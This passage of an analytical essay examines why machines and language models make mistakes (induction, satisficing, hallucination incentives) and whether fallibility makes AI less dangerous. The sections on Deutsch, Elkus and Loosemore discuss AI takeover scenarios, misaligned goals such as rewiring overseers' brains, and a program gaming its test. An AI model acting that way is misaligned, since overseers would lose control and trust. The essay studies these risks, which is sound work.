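Turing then takes the objection more seriously and argues that it confuses two kinds of mistake. Errors of functioning come from a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Philosophers usually ignore such faults and discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions and so by definition cannot make errors of functioning. (Kripke's argument gives a reason to doubt that a physical machine has a fixed design to depart from.) Errors of conclusion can arise when the machine's output has a meaning. A machine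 that prints English sentences or equations can print a false one, and a machine in perfect working order might do nothing but print "0 = 1".

The claim that "machines never make mistakes" is true of abstract machines only if "mistakes" means errors of functioning rather than errors of conclusion. Davidson could accept this distinction and still deny that the machine is mistaken in the way a person is, because Turing requires only that the output mean something to whoever reads it, not that it mean anything to the machine.

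### Conclusions that go beyond the evidence

Turing's more realistic example of an error of conclusion is a machine that reasons by scientific induction, drawing general conclusions from particular cases. He says we must expect such a method to lead to false results occasionally. People have the same trouble, and he remarks that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He thought his critics had done something similar when they looked at thousands of simple machines and concluded that no machine could ever think.

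No amount of care removes the risk of mistakes, as a puzzle from geometry shows. When straight lines join every pair of points marked on a circle, they divide the inside into regions. The largest possible number of regions is 1 for one point, 2 for two points, and then 4, 8 and 16 as each further point is added. Most people expect 32 next, but the answer is 31. They have not been careless, because doubling fits all the numbers they have seen, but infinitely many other rules fit them too. Whatever method a learner uses to guess the next number, some rule agrees with all the evidence so far and makes the guess false.

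A sixth observation would rule out doubling but leave infinitely many other rules that fit. A learner can be sure of avoiding a wrong rule only if it never goes beyond the cases it has already seen, and then it would be useless for anything new. A learner that does go further must prefer some of the fitting rules to others, perhaps because they are simpler. Computer scientists call this preference an inductive bias. It makes learning possible and determines which mistakes the learner will make. The image-recognition software that failed on cows at the beach had, in effect, preferred a rule that included the grass.

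This shows only that a learner cannot guarantee it will never be wrong. How often it is wrong depends on how orderly the world is and how much evidence the learner has. A system with a lot of evidence about a regular subject, such as English spelling, may rarely make mistakes. But a system that answers millions of questions on every subject will almost certainly get some wrong.

### Settling for a good enough answer

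Time and computation are limited too. During the Second World War, the operators of a German Enigma cipher machine could choose among 17,576 ring settings. In *The Essential Turing*, Jack Copeland describes how the British codebreaker John Herivel guessed that an operator sending his first message of the day would often use the letters already showing in the machine's windows, or ones very close to them. Codebreakers who assumed this had to try only twenty or thirty settings. When the assumption was false, they searched in the wrong place, but it was true often enough to help them break one of the main Enigma keys daily. Copeland calls this kind of rule, which cuts down a search without guaranteeing the right result, a heuristic.

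Turing suggested in 1948 that intellectual activity consists mainly of search, and the American researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell arrived at the same idea about eight years later. Simon also argued that people satisfice, which means that they set a standard and stop searching when they find an option that meets it. They raise the standard if good options keep turning up and lower it if none do. Economists had usually assumed that a rational person compares all the options and picks the best, but Simon argued that people rarely know all the options and could not compare them if they did.

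Suppose that someone is selling a house. Each offer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the seller cannot go back to an earlier offer, and waiting for another one costs *c*. If the seller has an offer of *x*, the expected gain from waiting for one more is

(100 − *x*)² ÷ 200

The seller should wait as long as this is more than *c*. If *c* is 2, the two are equal when *x* is 80, so she should take the first offer of 80 or more. She might accept 82 on Monday and miss a buyer who would have paid 97 on Tuesday. In hindsight that would be a mistake, but her rule does well on average. A seller who always held out for 97 would usually lose more by waiting than she gained from the higher price.

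Simon doubted that people make even this kind of calculation. Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and other psychologists have since developed a theory called resource rationality, which holds that the mind uses methods that give good results for the amount of computation they require. Many well-known biases then look like side effects of saving computation. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people start from the number they have in mind and adjust it in steps. Each step takes time, and later steps improve the estimate less, so at some point another step is not worth the effort. A person who stops there will end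 up too close to the starting number.

If this is right, any machine with limited computation should take shortcuts that cause errors, and it should make fewer of these errors when it can compute for longer. DeepSeek's letter-counting error fits this prediction, since a related model avoided it by spelling the word out first. But this is only one case, and the two models had different training.

A standard complaint against explanations of this kind is that researchers can make almost any bias look efficient after the fact if they can assume that thinking takes as much time and effort as they like. The theory is testable only when they can measure that time and effort separately. This may be easier with machines than with people, because engineers can count a program's operations.

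### Falsehoods copied from people

Language models can also go wrong because they learn from text that people wrote. TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of questions that people often get wrong, includes one about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. GPT-3 answered that it can help, which is a common myth.

The researchers tested whether copying was the cause. Within one family of models, the largest was 17 percentage points less truthful than one about a sixtieth of its size. But when the researchers changed a few words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, with no popular misconception attached, the larger models did better. This suggests that the larger models had trouble with questions to which people had supplied a false answer, rather than with questions in general. But the researchers had chosen many of the original questions because GPT-3 failed on them, so its score is weak evidence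 of how often it would repeat a myth in ordinary use.

Newer models do better, but TruthfulQA is no longer a good measure of how much better. Its questions have been public since 2021, so models may have been trained on them. In 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja also showed that a simple set of rules could pick the right option on almost 80% of the original multiple-choice version without using the question. The tests by Koopman and Zuccon and by Richter's team are a better guide. Chatbots rejected most myths when the question was neutral, but often failed to challenge them when a teacher's request assumed they were true. On this evidence, later training has made models much less likely to assert myths, but has done less to make them challenge myths that other people repeat.

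### Why models guess

DeepSeek-V3 could not have copied the birthdays it invented, since nobody had written them down. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model would produce such falsehoods even if its training text contained no errors. A model could easily avoid them by answering "I don't know" to everything or by reciting only documents it had seen, but neither approach would score well in pretraining, which rewards a model for giving the right probabilities to human text, including text it has not seen. A model that does this well must give some probability to new sentences, and some of those will be false.

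They prove this by comparing the writing of statements with the easier task of sorting them. Take a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's errors as a writer then have a lower limit:

share of false replies ≥ 2 × share of statements missorted − (valid replies ÷ false replies) − δ

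The bracket is the number of possible valid replies to a question divided by the number of possible false ones. A question about a birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the bracket is about 0.005. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and their total probability in real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ is close to zero and the model misclassifies 10% of statements about birthdays, at least about 19% of its replies about them will be false.

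The number of facts that appear only once in the training text provides a rough estimate of how many are missing from it, which is why the share of birthdays that appear only once matters to the error rate. Turing devised the method, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Later training could teach a model to admit when it does not know. Kalai and colleagues think that it often fails to because of how developers score their models. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect

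*p* − *L* × (1 − *p*)

if it answers. When wrong answers cost nothing, this is just *p*, so guessing always pays, even with a one-in-a-thousand chance. When a wrong answer costs 3 points, a model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and it should abstain. It should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. In general, the threshold is *L* ÷ (1 + *L*).

The effect is large over a whole test. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others. If wrong answers lose no points, a model that abstains on the other 40 scores 60, and one that guesses scores 64 on average, with 36 wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the model that abstains still scores 60, but the one that guesses averages 64 − 108 = −44. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine marked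 answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

In a later, peer-reviewed version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple remedy on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. Over 4,326 factual questions, this reduced the number of both wrong and right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. They propose that each test question should state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless.

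The arithmetic is sound, but it is harder to show that scoring is the main reason hallucinations persist. The experiment concerns which method a developer would choose, and does not compare models trained under different scoring rules. Other parts of training also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate a model's replies often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that training passes this preference on to the model. Raters would still have this preference if the tests changed.

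Kalai and colleagues observe that students bluff in exams for much the same reason. Some exams, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges, deduct marks for wrong answers to discourage bluffing. But students also live outside exams, where people who make up facts such as birthdays are soon embarrassed. A model's training may include little of that kind of correction.

This account also helps with a dispute over whether hallucinations are inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucinations on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a calculator and a list of questions with known answers, and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. The two claims are compatible because Xu and colleagues count any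 departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know" when the question has an answer. When a system can't answer correctly, it must either give a wrong answer or decline to answer, a choice Turing described in 1947.

### The same cause can produce different mistakes

Even if people and machines err for the same general reasons, they may not make the same mistakes. Given the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 again, a learner that prefers simple multiplication will predict 32, while one that prefers smooth curves might fit the simplest polynomial and predict 31. If the sequence counts regions in a circle, 31 is correct, but if it counts bacteria that double every hour, 32 is. Both learners can err because they go beyond their evidence, but they err on different questions.

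Shortcuts also depend on what a system finds easy. Counting the letters in a short word is easy for a person, but a model that receives the word in chunks has to do extra work to recover the letters. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is slow for a person and trivial for a calculator. Griffiths argued in 2020 that much of what is distinctive about human intelligence comes from having one lifetime of experience, one brain to compute with and only slow ways of sharing what we know. Machines can learn from far more text than anyone could read, use more processors and copy what they have learned exactly. On his account, we should expect them to solve problems differently, and so presumably to fail differently. Turing seems to have expected this too, at least in arithmetic, since his machine had to imitate human mistakes to avoid being recognized as a machine.

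A model that learns from human writing does pick up human preferences along with facts, and it may well predict 32 because so many people do. The clearest case is a copied myth, where the machine repeats a falsehood that people believe. But the chatbots in these tests gave up a myth much more readily than teachers do, so even here the likeness may be only in the wording. Experiments have to measure how often people and machines fail on the same questions.

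None of these arguments sets a minimum error rate, either. If waiting for another offer cost the house seller 0.02 instead of 2, she should hold out for 98 instead of 80. A machine that could search at that lower cost would still satisfice and sometimes miss an offer of 99, but it would usually get a better price than she did.

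## The view that a fallible AI is less to be feared

Some people fear intelligent machines less because they expect them to make mistakes. Some argue that a machine that can be wrong is only another mind like ours, others that its plans will fail, and still others that it will be too confused to do much harm. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so they need separate answers.

### Machines as people

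The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, takes his theory of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch 2019) argues that all thinking consists of guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses. For example, to copy a neighbour who is cutting a groove in wood and gathering kindling, you have to guess that he wants to make a fire. Most guesses are wrong at first, because there are more ways to be wrong than to be right. No test can show that the surviving guesses are true, or even probably true, so a thinker can only keep looking for errors.

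Deutsch uses the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) only for a machine that can create explanations. Since he thinks there is only one way to do that, he concludes that an AGI would be a person and would be dangerous "exactly as humans are". Some AGIs would be criminals, as some people are, but an AGI that grew up with full rights in an open society would have no special reason to become its enemy. In a dialogue with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch guesses that at most one child in 100 million becomes a serious danger to society. He thinks that if AGIs ever cause a catastrophe, it will most likely be a slave revolt by AGIs we forced to work for us.

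Present systems are not people in this sense. Deutsch calls them "obedient optimizers", according to Digital Trends' *The father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person*. Chess programs have improved because programmers restricted them ever more narrowly to moves that might win, whereas an AGI could get bored with winning and invent another game. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he would be convinced a model had general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem. His comparison with people therefore gives no reason to fear today's chatbots and coding agents less. He is calm about a mind that someone has forced into a single fixed purpose for a different reason. He thinks it would be bad at overcoming difficulties nobody had foreseen.

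Followers of Popper sometimes say that nobody, including an AI, has a privileged way to reach the truth. They compare AIs to children who grow up alone on a desert island. Such children would avoid some of our culture's mistakes but make new ones. Critics reply that nobody can know this before the AI exists, because its rationality will depend on its design. They add that an AI with biases of its own might still be far more rational than any human.

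The Popperians answer that people are universal knowledge creators, meaning that a person can in principle create any knowledge that any other thinker can. An AGI would be universal too. Either could discover and correct its biases, so the ones it started with wouldn't matter much in the long run.

I think this answer confuses what a mind can eventually do with how well it does it. Deutsch points out in Walker's dialogue that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer. With enough extra memory, it could run the same chess program as a supercomputer and find the same moves, but so slowly that it would lose every timed game. Likewise, two minds might be able to correct all the same errors, even if one needs an afternoon and the other needs thirty years. So the critics' point holds even if the Popperians are right about universality.

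### Speed, copies and bad company

An AGI that thought as we do but a thousand times faster would do a week's thinking in about ten minutes. Deutsch calls the worry about better hardware a fallacy because the same technology will speed up human thought, as writing and tally marks did long ago. Interviewing him in *David Deutsch*, Patel doubted that anyone could expand the speed and memory of brains so easily. Patel seems right at least about the timing. A program can move to a faster processor the day the processor goes on sale, but nobody yet knows how to do the same for a brain, so a great deal could happen first even if people eventually catch up.

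A better reply to the worry about speed is that finding things out takes more than thinking. Deutsch and Pinker agree that an AGI would have to do experiments to improve its hardware, and that experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. A trial of a new drug, for example, can't end before the patients have had time to recover. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine could learn everything overnight, but it is less reassuring about a machine that uses what people already know, such as how to break into a badly protected computer.

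The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a different problem when he suggested that nobody could punish a robot that can store copies of itself. Deutsch replies that a running copy needs hardware, which the AGI would have to share with it, and that courts could fine an AGI as they fine people. He compares an AGI that kept a backup to escape justice with a gangster who sends his men to commit crimes and take the blame, which the law has ways of dealing with. His reply assumes that the AGI pays for the copies. A company that wants more workers might pay for them itself, as companies already do when they run many copies of one model.

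The estimate of one child in 100 million also implies a different kind of risk when minds can be copied. Suppose, generously, that the same rate holds for AGIs. If people raised a million AGIs separately, there would be about a 1% chance that at least one was dangerous, and it would almost certainly be the only one. If they raised a single AGI and copied it a million times, the chance that any were dangerous would fall to one in 100 million, but in that case all million would be. The expected number of dangerous AGIs is the same either way, but a society that can cope with scattered criminals might not be able to cope with a million dangerous AGIs at once. We also have little reason to expect the human rate to hold, since parents have raised billions of children who share their biology and nobody has raised an AGI.

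It may not be very reassuring to hear that an AI is as dangerous as people. Deutsch himself lists slavery, the burning of infidels and dictatorships that murdered entire harmless populations among the things people have done. Many of those responsible held false beliefs about their victims, and those beliefs helped cause the killing. He also thinks that prehistoric cultures suppressed nearly every new idea for hundreds of thousands of years, which suggests that error correction can fail for a very long time. In another essay, *Creative blocks*, he grants that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people, and could do "enormous harm" by turning to evil.

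Some of his followers add that a mind that understood the world better than we do would also have better ethics. I don't see how they can rely on this. If no method guarantees truth in physics, presumably none does in ethics either, and a brilliant AGI might hold a terrible moral theory for years before noticing the mistake.

Pinker objected in the dialogue that goals are separate from intelligence. He asked why a powerful computer would mind being a slave unless someone had given it a desire for freedom. Deutsch answered that a creative system can't be obedient, because nobody knows in advance which ideas it will need. If engineers in 1900 had built a machine to find new sources of electricity but made it unable to think about uranium, it would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker accepted this point about knowledge but asked why it should apply to goals. Deutsch replied that a creative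 machine has to decide whether to pursue steam, chemistry or sunlight, and so needs values that it can change. This shows that the machine must be able to change its intermediate aims, but it might still pursue all of them for the sake of one fixed final aim, as a prospector searches one valley after another for the same gold.

### The world pushes back

In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus criticises stories in which an AI without a body takes over the world by bribing, blackmailing and persuading people to act for it. He borrows the word "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used it to describe how information proves false, equipment breaks and people fail to do as they are told. In the stories, friction disrupts only human plans. Elkus thinks it would disrupt the plans of a machine that depended on people just as much.

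His main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it largely in secret and needed to know who would collaborate and who would fight. Informants told spies what the spies wanted to hear, the spies did the same for senior officers, and the officers did the same for Putin. Being smarter would have helped Putin only if it had led him to distrust the reports.

Elkus also gives examples of people outwitting machines. Uber and Lyft drivers banded together to trick the companies' software into raising prices. Businesses measure their success online by counting users and clicks, many of which are fake, and an AI that learned about people from such data would learn many falsehoods. He also finds it ironic that researchers worry they can't get machines to do what people intend, yet imagine that a machine could easily get people to do what it intends.

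Simple arithmetic supports Elkus's view. If a plan has twenty independent steps, each with a 90% chance of working, and a single failure ruins the plan, it has only about a 12% chance of success. Plans that need more people tend to have more such steps. Elkus admits that none of this decisively refutes the stories, but it makes a smooth takeover by a lone mastermind less likely.

Harm, however, may need no grand plan. Putin's own plan failed, and the war has still killed a great many people. A machine that attempted to seize power and got it wrong might do terrible damage on the way. Other harmful activities have no long chain of steps to break. If a fraudulent email deceives one reader in ten thousand, a program that sends a million of them will find about a hundred victims, and the 999,900 people who ignored it will not have got in its way. One of the stories that Elkus criticises draws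 on the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that hackers and computer viruses have already stolen huge sums and disabled important systems over the internet. A virus has no theory of human nature to get wrong. (OpenAI's agents have since hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.)

In other cases people cooperate because they want the machine to work. Nurses who give the doses that a hospital program recommends do not have to be bribed or deceived. If the program were wrong, they would give patients the wrong doses, and the program's need for their cooperation would limit the harm only if a nurse happened to refuse.

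Friction also hinders people who are trying to prevent harm. Elkus cites the failure of American public health bodies to persuade people to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic, even though they had vast amounts of information and were asking for something easy. He means this as a warning to would-be masterminds, but the health bodies were trying to stop the harm, and the virus causing it could spread without anyone being persuaded. A campaign to shut down a dangerous AI might need thousands of companies and dozens of governments to agree, and the same stubbornness that spoils the AI's plans could prevent that agreement.

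Friction therefore offers considerable comfort if a machine must recruit many human helpers before it can do anything, but little if people have already connected it to their money, computers and hospitals.

### Too mistaken to be dangerous

In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore argues that some frightening scenarios contradict themselves. In one, programmers tell a superintelligent machine to make people happy, and it decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. In another, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, programmers train a machine to recognise smiling faces as a sign of happiness, and it fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had already complained that this machine is intelligent enough to control a galaxy but can't tell a smiley from a human face.

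Loosemore develops the complaint into an argument about fallibility. A superintelligent machine would know that it can reach bad conclusions, because it would know that many of its concepts are vague, that new information can overturn its beliefs, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it often has to stop searching before it has considered everything. If its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan is a bad conclusion caused by an error in its design, and it goes ahead anyway, it must be treating its conclusions as beyond question, which Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. This contradicts what it knows about its own fallibility. Loosemore also sees no reason why a machine that ignores overwhelming evidence on this occasion would not have done so all along, and he argues that a machine that had always reasoned like that could never have become superintelligent.

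The usual reply is that the machine can know what people want without wanting it. One early commenter on Loosemore's essay imagined programmers who tell a machine to maximise a quantity called B001, which they believe captures benevolence, when they actually mean a different quantity, B002. A clever machine will discover that its programmers would have preferred B002, but it will go on choosing whatever gives the most B001, because that is how they built it to choose.

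Such a machine involves no contradiction. Knowing that it is fallible gives it a reason to check whether the dopamine drip produces the most B001, but no reason to ask whether B001 was the right thing to maximise, unless it also cares about the answer. In the terms used so far, the machine has a misaligned goal but no false belief, and it was the programmers who made the mistake.

Others have defended Loosemore's conclusion with a different argument. To overpower humanity, they say, a machine would have to get countless difficult things right, so its makers must have succeeded at nearly everything, and it would be odd if they had failed only at giving it the right goal. But a machine's failures can reveal its false beliefs without revealing that its goal is wrong. A burglar who is wrong about a lock finds out when the door stays shut, but if he is wrong to steal, opening the door and getting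 the money won't show him that. A machine that improves itself by noticing when it fails will lose its false beliefs about locks, chemistry and people, because they get in the way of its goal, but this process won't correct the goal itself.

Loosemore is right that programmers could require the machine to consult them before it acts. Yudkowsky had called this kind of check a very good idea, but he worried that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approved of everything. Loosemore reasonably asks why the machine didn't consult them before the rewiring, and he is right that a machine need not put efficiency above everything else. But a machine that asks permission for every action is safe because somebody designed it to ask and the design worked, not because the machine is fallible.

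Fallibility might help if the machine's goal were to do what people want and it treated its instructions as imperfect evidence of their wishes. It would then treat an objection from the programmers as evidence that it had misunderstood them, and if it allowed for its own limits, it would stop. This is a good design to aim for, but the makers would have to succeed in building it.

Loosemore contrasted a logical machine, which follows explicit goals to the letter, with one that satisfies many weak constraints at once, as he thought human minds do. He favoured the second kind, and the language models built since he wrote are much closer to it. They usually interpret informal requests as people intended, which makes the literal-minded machine a less plausible picture of what we will build. But a machine can still know something without being motivated to act on it. The chatbots that let neuromyths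 pass in a teacher's request mostly had the correct information, but their habit of agreeing with users probably determined the reply.

Loosemore's point about the machine's past is weaker still, because a machine could be formidable at some things without being sensible about everything. A careful surgeon may believe in astrology, and DeepSeek's model could write a competent essay while miscounting the Ds in its own name.

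### Whether error is a fixed limit

All three arguments assume that machines will keep making mistakes, but machines may be able to reduce them a great deal. The essay *Increasingly bizarre typos?* begins with its author's habit of typing entirely wrong words and considers whether future AIs, with their longer chains of thought, will make even stranger mistakes. It concludes that they won't, because of a discovery about machines with unreliable parts.

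Suppose that three checkers look at the same answer, that each is wrong 10% of the time, and that we go with the majority. If they err independently, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or when all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

Taking the majority answer of three checkers reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. With five checkers it is about 0.9%, and with nine about 0.09%. But this works only if each checker is right more often than not. If each is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three will be wrong about 65% of the time.

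In a real machine, whatever counts the votes can fail too. If the three inputs are each wrong with probability *p* and the part that counts the votes reverses the result with probability *e*, the output is wrong with probability

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*p*² − 2*p*³)

Suppose *e* is 1% and *p* starts at 10%. One round of voting reduces the error rate to 3.7%. Voting again on three independent results with that error rate reduces it to 1.4%, and with further rounds it settles just above 1%. If *e* is 20%, each round raises the error rate until the output is no better than a coin toss. In this arrangement, voting stops errors from accumulating only if *e* is below one in six.

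Without error correction, a calculation of a thousand steps that each fail 1% of the time would almost never come out right. But *Increasingly bizarre typos?* explains that if the error rate of each part is below some threshold, a moderate amount of extra machinery can bring the error of the whole system as close to zero as we like. The mathematician John von Neumann proved this for ordinary computers, and Michael Ben-Or and Dorit Aharonov proved a similar result for quantum computers. People have some error correction too, but the essay argues that it is too patchy to get us below the threshold in many areas. A machine that designed itself could presumably do better.

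This arithmetic holds only if the checkers fail independently. If the three always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, just as one checker would be, and adding more like them wouldn't help. A mix of shared and independent errors is more likely. Suppose that something misleads all the checkers at once 5% of the time, and that they otherwise err independently, so that each is wrong 10% of the time overall. A majority of three is then wrong about 5.8% of the time, and adding checkers can't bring that below 5%.

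This matters for proposals to make AI safe by having AIs check one another. In Shapira's debate *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, the AI developer Craig Kaplan puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% and says that a network of AIs could reduce it to less than 0.01%, partly because they could check each other's work faster than people can think. Voting can reduce errors that much if the checkers err independently. If thirteen such checkers each erred 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong slightly less than 0.01% of the time. Copies of one model do not err independently, and neither do different models that learned the same myth from the same websites. To believe a figure like Kaplan's, we would need to know how often the AIs in the network err at the same time.

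It can also be hard to say what counts as an error. We know whether a transistor should have produced a 0 or a 1, but it is often unclear whether a thought is mistaken. *Increasingly bizarre typos?* grants that a complete definition of error would be as hard to give as a formal specification of AI itself, but argues that people can often recognise a mistake without being able to define one, and that checking an idea is often easier than having it. For example, finding two numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 does. Computer scientists widely believe that solutions to some problems are far easier to check than to find, though nobody has proved it. A machine can throw out its bad ideas where checking is easy, but some ideas are hard to check, such as the idea that a new law will make people happier in fifty years.

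The essay's other caveat is that too much error correction can stifle creativity. New ideas often come from connections between slightly related things, and a system that immediately corrected every deviation would lose them. With too little correction, a long train of thought turns into noise. The essay suggests that a machine should work near the boundary between too much correction and too little, then check its important decisions more rigorously, as a mathematician turns a hunch into a proof. Deutsch might object that voting can only choose among answers already proposed, and that a good new theory usually starts with only one supporter. Both points suggest that error correction will work better for arithmetic, engineering and carrying out plans than for discovering new explanations.

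A machine may not need new explanations to be dangerous, and reliable execution is useful for bad purposes as well as good ones. Redundancy removes only departures from the standard the checkers apply. Nine copies of the video service's program could outvote a copy that occasionally made a dull choice, but they would still pick whatever kept people watching.

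## The view that a machine which errs differently is still dangerous

A machine can hurt someone without a plan and without a mind like ours. People who hold this view can accept that machines err in ways quite unlike ours, and even that machines have no beliefs, but they deny that either makes machines safer.

### Three conditions for harm

A machine's mistake does harm only if three conditions are met. The machine must be able to affect something that matters, either directly or through people who follow its advice. It must do the wrong thing. And whatever was supposed to stop the wrong action, such as a supervisor, an alarm or a second program, must fail.

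A machine can do harm when it is able to act, it takes a wrong action, and no check stops it. None of these conditions requires the machine to make a human kind of mistake. People give a machine the ability to act when they connect it to a pump, a bank account or a steering wheel, and they can do so without settling whether it has beliefs. A loose wire, a bad inference, an unlucky choice of token or a misaligned goal can produce a wrong action. A check can fail because the person in charge of it was tired, or because nobody had thought of the case.

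The fact that a machine lacks our kind of mind is not enough to show that it is less dangerous. We would also have to show that this lack makes at least one of the three conditions harder to meet. This is a reasonable argument when someone defeats a check on purpose. An embezzler hides his thefts from the auditors because he wants the money and fears prison, and a machine that wants nothing has no such motive. But most checks fail without anyone working against them. Training can also produce behaviour that gets round a check without anything we would have to call a wish. For example, a program rewarded for passing a test may end up exploiting a flaw in the test.

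This argument doesn't show that machines are dangerous, let alone more dangerous than people, because that depends on how often the three conditions occur together.

### A mistake no driver would make

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the road was dry and lit, and the car was driving itself at 45 miles an hour. It detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was still roughly 110 metres away, which is more than an alert driver needs to stop at that speed. The software tracked her until the crash. It first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times, but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration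 for jaywalking pedestrians".

The safeguard was a human operator in the driver's seat. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that she looked away from the road for at least the last five seconds before the crash, and that police thought she had probably been streaming a television show on her phone. Uber banned phones at the wheel and had a policy of random checks, but it couldn't show investigators when anyone had checked for phone use.

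In *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, the American philosopher Michael Huemer, who doubts that present computers are conscious, treats the crash as a reason to worry about machines that have no minds. People also cause accidents by texting or driving drunk, he says, but nobody watching the road would think a pedestrian with a bicycle was no reason to slow down. He thinks the software could make this error because it did not understand what a person is or why you shouldn't run one over. He allows that self-driving cars might still be safer than human drivers overall, but he worries that a similar error in a more important task, such as controlling weapons, might start a war.

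Huemer updates the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room" to show that computers don't understand anything. In his version, you spend a million years alone in a room, multiplying and adding numbers from a giant book, and then pass a string of numbers out through a slot. Unknown to you, the string encodes a chatbot's reply to someone's message. You have understood neither the message nor the reply, and Huemer sees no reason to think a computer doing the same calculations would understand them. The usual answer is that you are only one part of the system in the room, and the understanding might belong to the whole.

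Whoever is right about that, his practical conclusion needs only the premise that machines sometimes fail in situations that people handle easily. The investigators' findings support this premise, though they point to a more ordinary cause. The designers hadn't accounted for people who cross the road away from a pedestrian crossing, a case that a learner driver doesn't need a separate lesson to handle. (Huemer writes that the software recognised Herzberg as a person too late, but the investigators found that it never did.)

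Huemer does not expect errors like this to wipe out humanity. Killing everyone would take a long and very specific series of actions, including a response to everything people did to survive, and a programming error is very unlikely to produce such a series by chance. The Uber car failed to brake, but it didn't swerve after Herzberg as she moved out of the way. This argument is convincing about accidents but, as one of his readers pointed out, less so about systems that developers train to reach a goal. The chess program AlphaZero finds a way to win among an enormous number of possible games, responding to whatever its opponent tries, presumably without consciously wanting to win. If a machine can be that purposeful without conscious desires, we can't infer much about what it might do from its lack of them.

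He also expects people to keep large advantages over any AI, like those a prison guard has over a genius in a cell. The operator in Tempe had such an advantage, since she could have taken over from the car at any moment, but it didn't help while she was looking at her phone.

### Safeguards built for people

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that the problem lies in our safeguards, which people built against their own typical errors. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Surgical teams mark the limb that needs the operation and count the instruments afterwards.

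Such defences work because we have a good idea of when and where people go wrong. People make mistakes at the edges of what they know, so someone who makes one mistake in calculus will probably make others. They do worse when tired or distracted. They also tend to give some warning, because someone who is bad at calculus will often say "I don't know". According to Schneier and Sanders, language models err at seemingly random times and on any subject, and sound as confident when wrong as when right. A model might correctly explain what makes a product profitable and then get wrong what money is.

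Errors are harder to catch when an editor can't predict where they are. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 20 errors, and an editor has time to check 100 answers. If 18 of the errors are among the 100 hardest questions, she can check those and catch 90% of the errors. If the errors are spread randomly and look like correct answers, she will catch about 2 of the 20, or 10%, however careful she is.

However, the claim that models' errors do not cluster was too strong. According to Kalai and colleagues, invented answers concentrate on facts that the training text rarely mentions, which are roughly the facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Chatbots also do badly at counting letters and at challenging myths that a user takes for granted. These clusters may look random to us because human errors cluster elsewhere. An editor could check for these errors first, but she would have to learn where to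 look instead of relying on what she knows about human mistakes.

The claim about confidence is partly out of date. The newer model in the OpenAI comparison described earlier often declined to answer, so models can give some warning. But when it did answer, it was wrong more than half the time.

Schneier and Sanders qualify their contrast between human and machine mistakes. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, but they also alter people's answers to opinion polls. One reader of Schneier's blog added that each generation of models makes different mistakes in different proportions, so a defence against this year's errors may not work against next year's. If he is right, that is a problem in itself. Bookkeepers and surgeons have had time to find out what works because people have made much the same mistakes for centuries.

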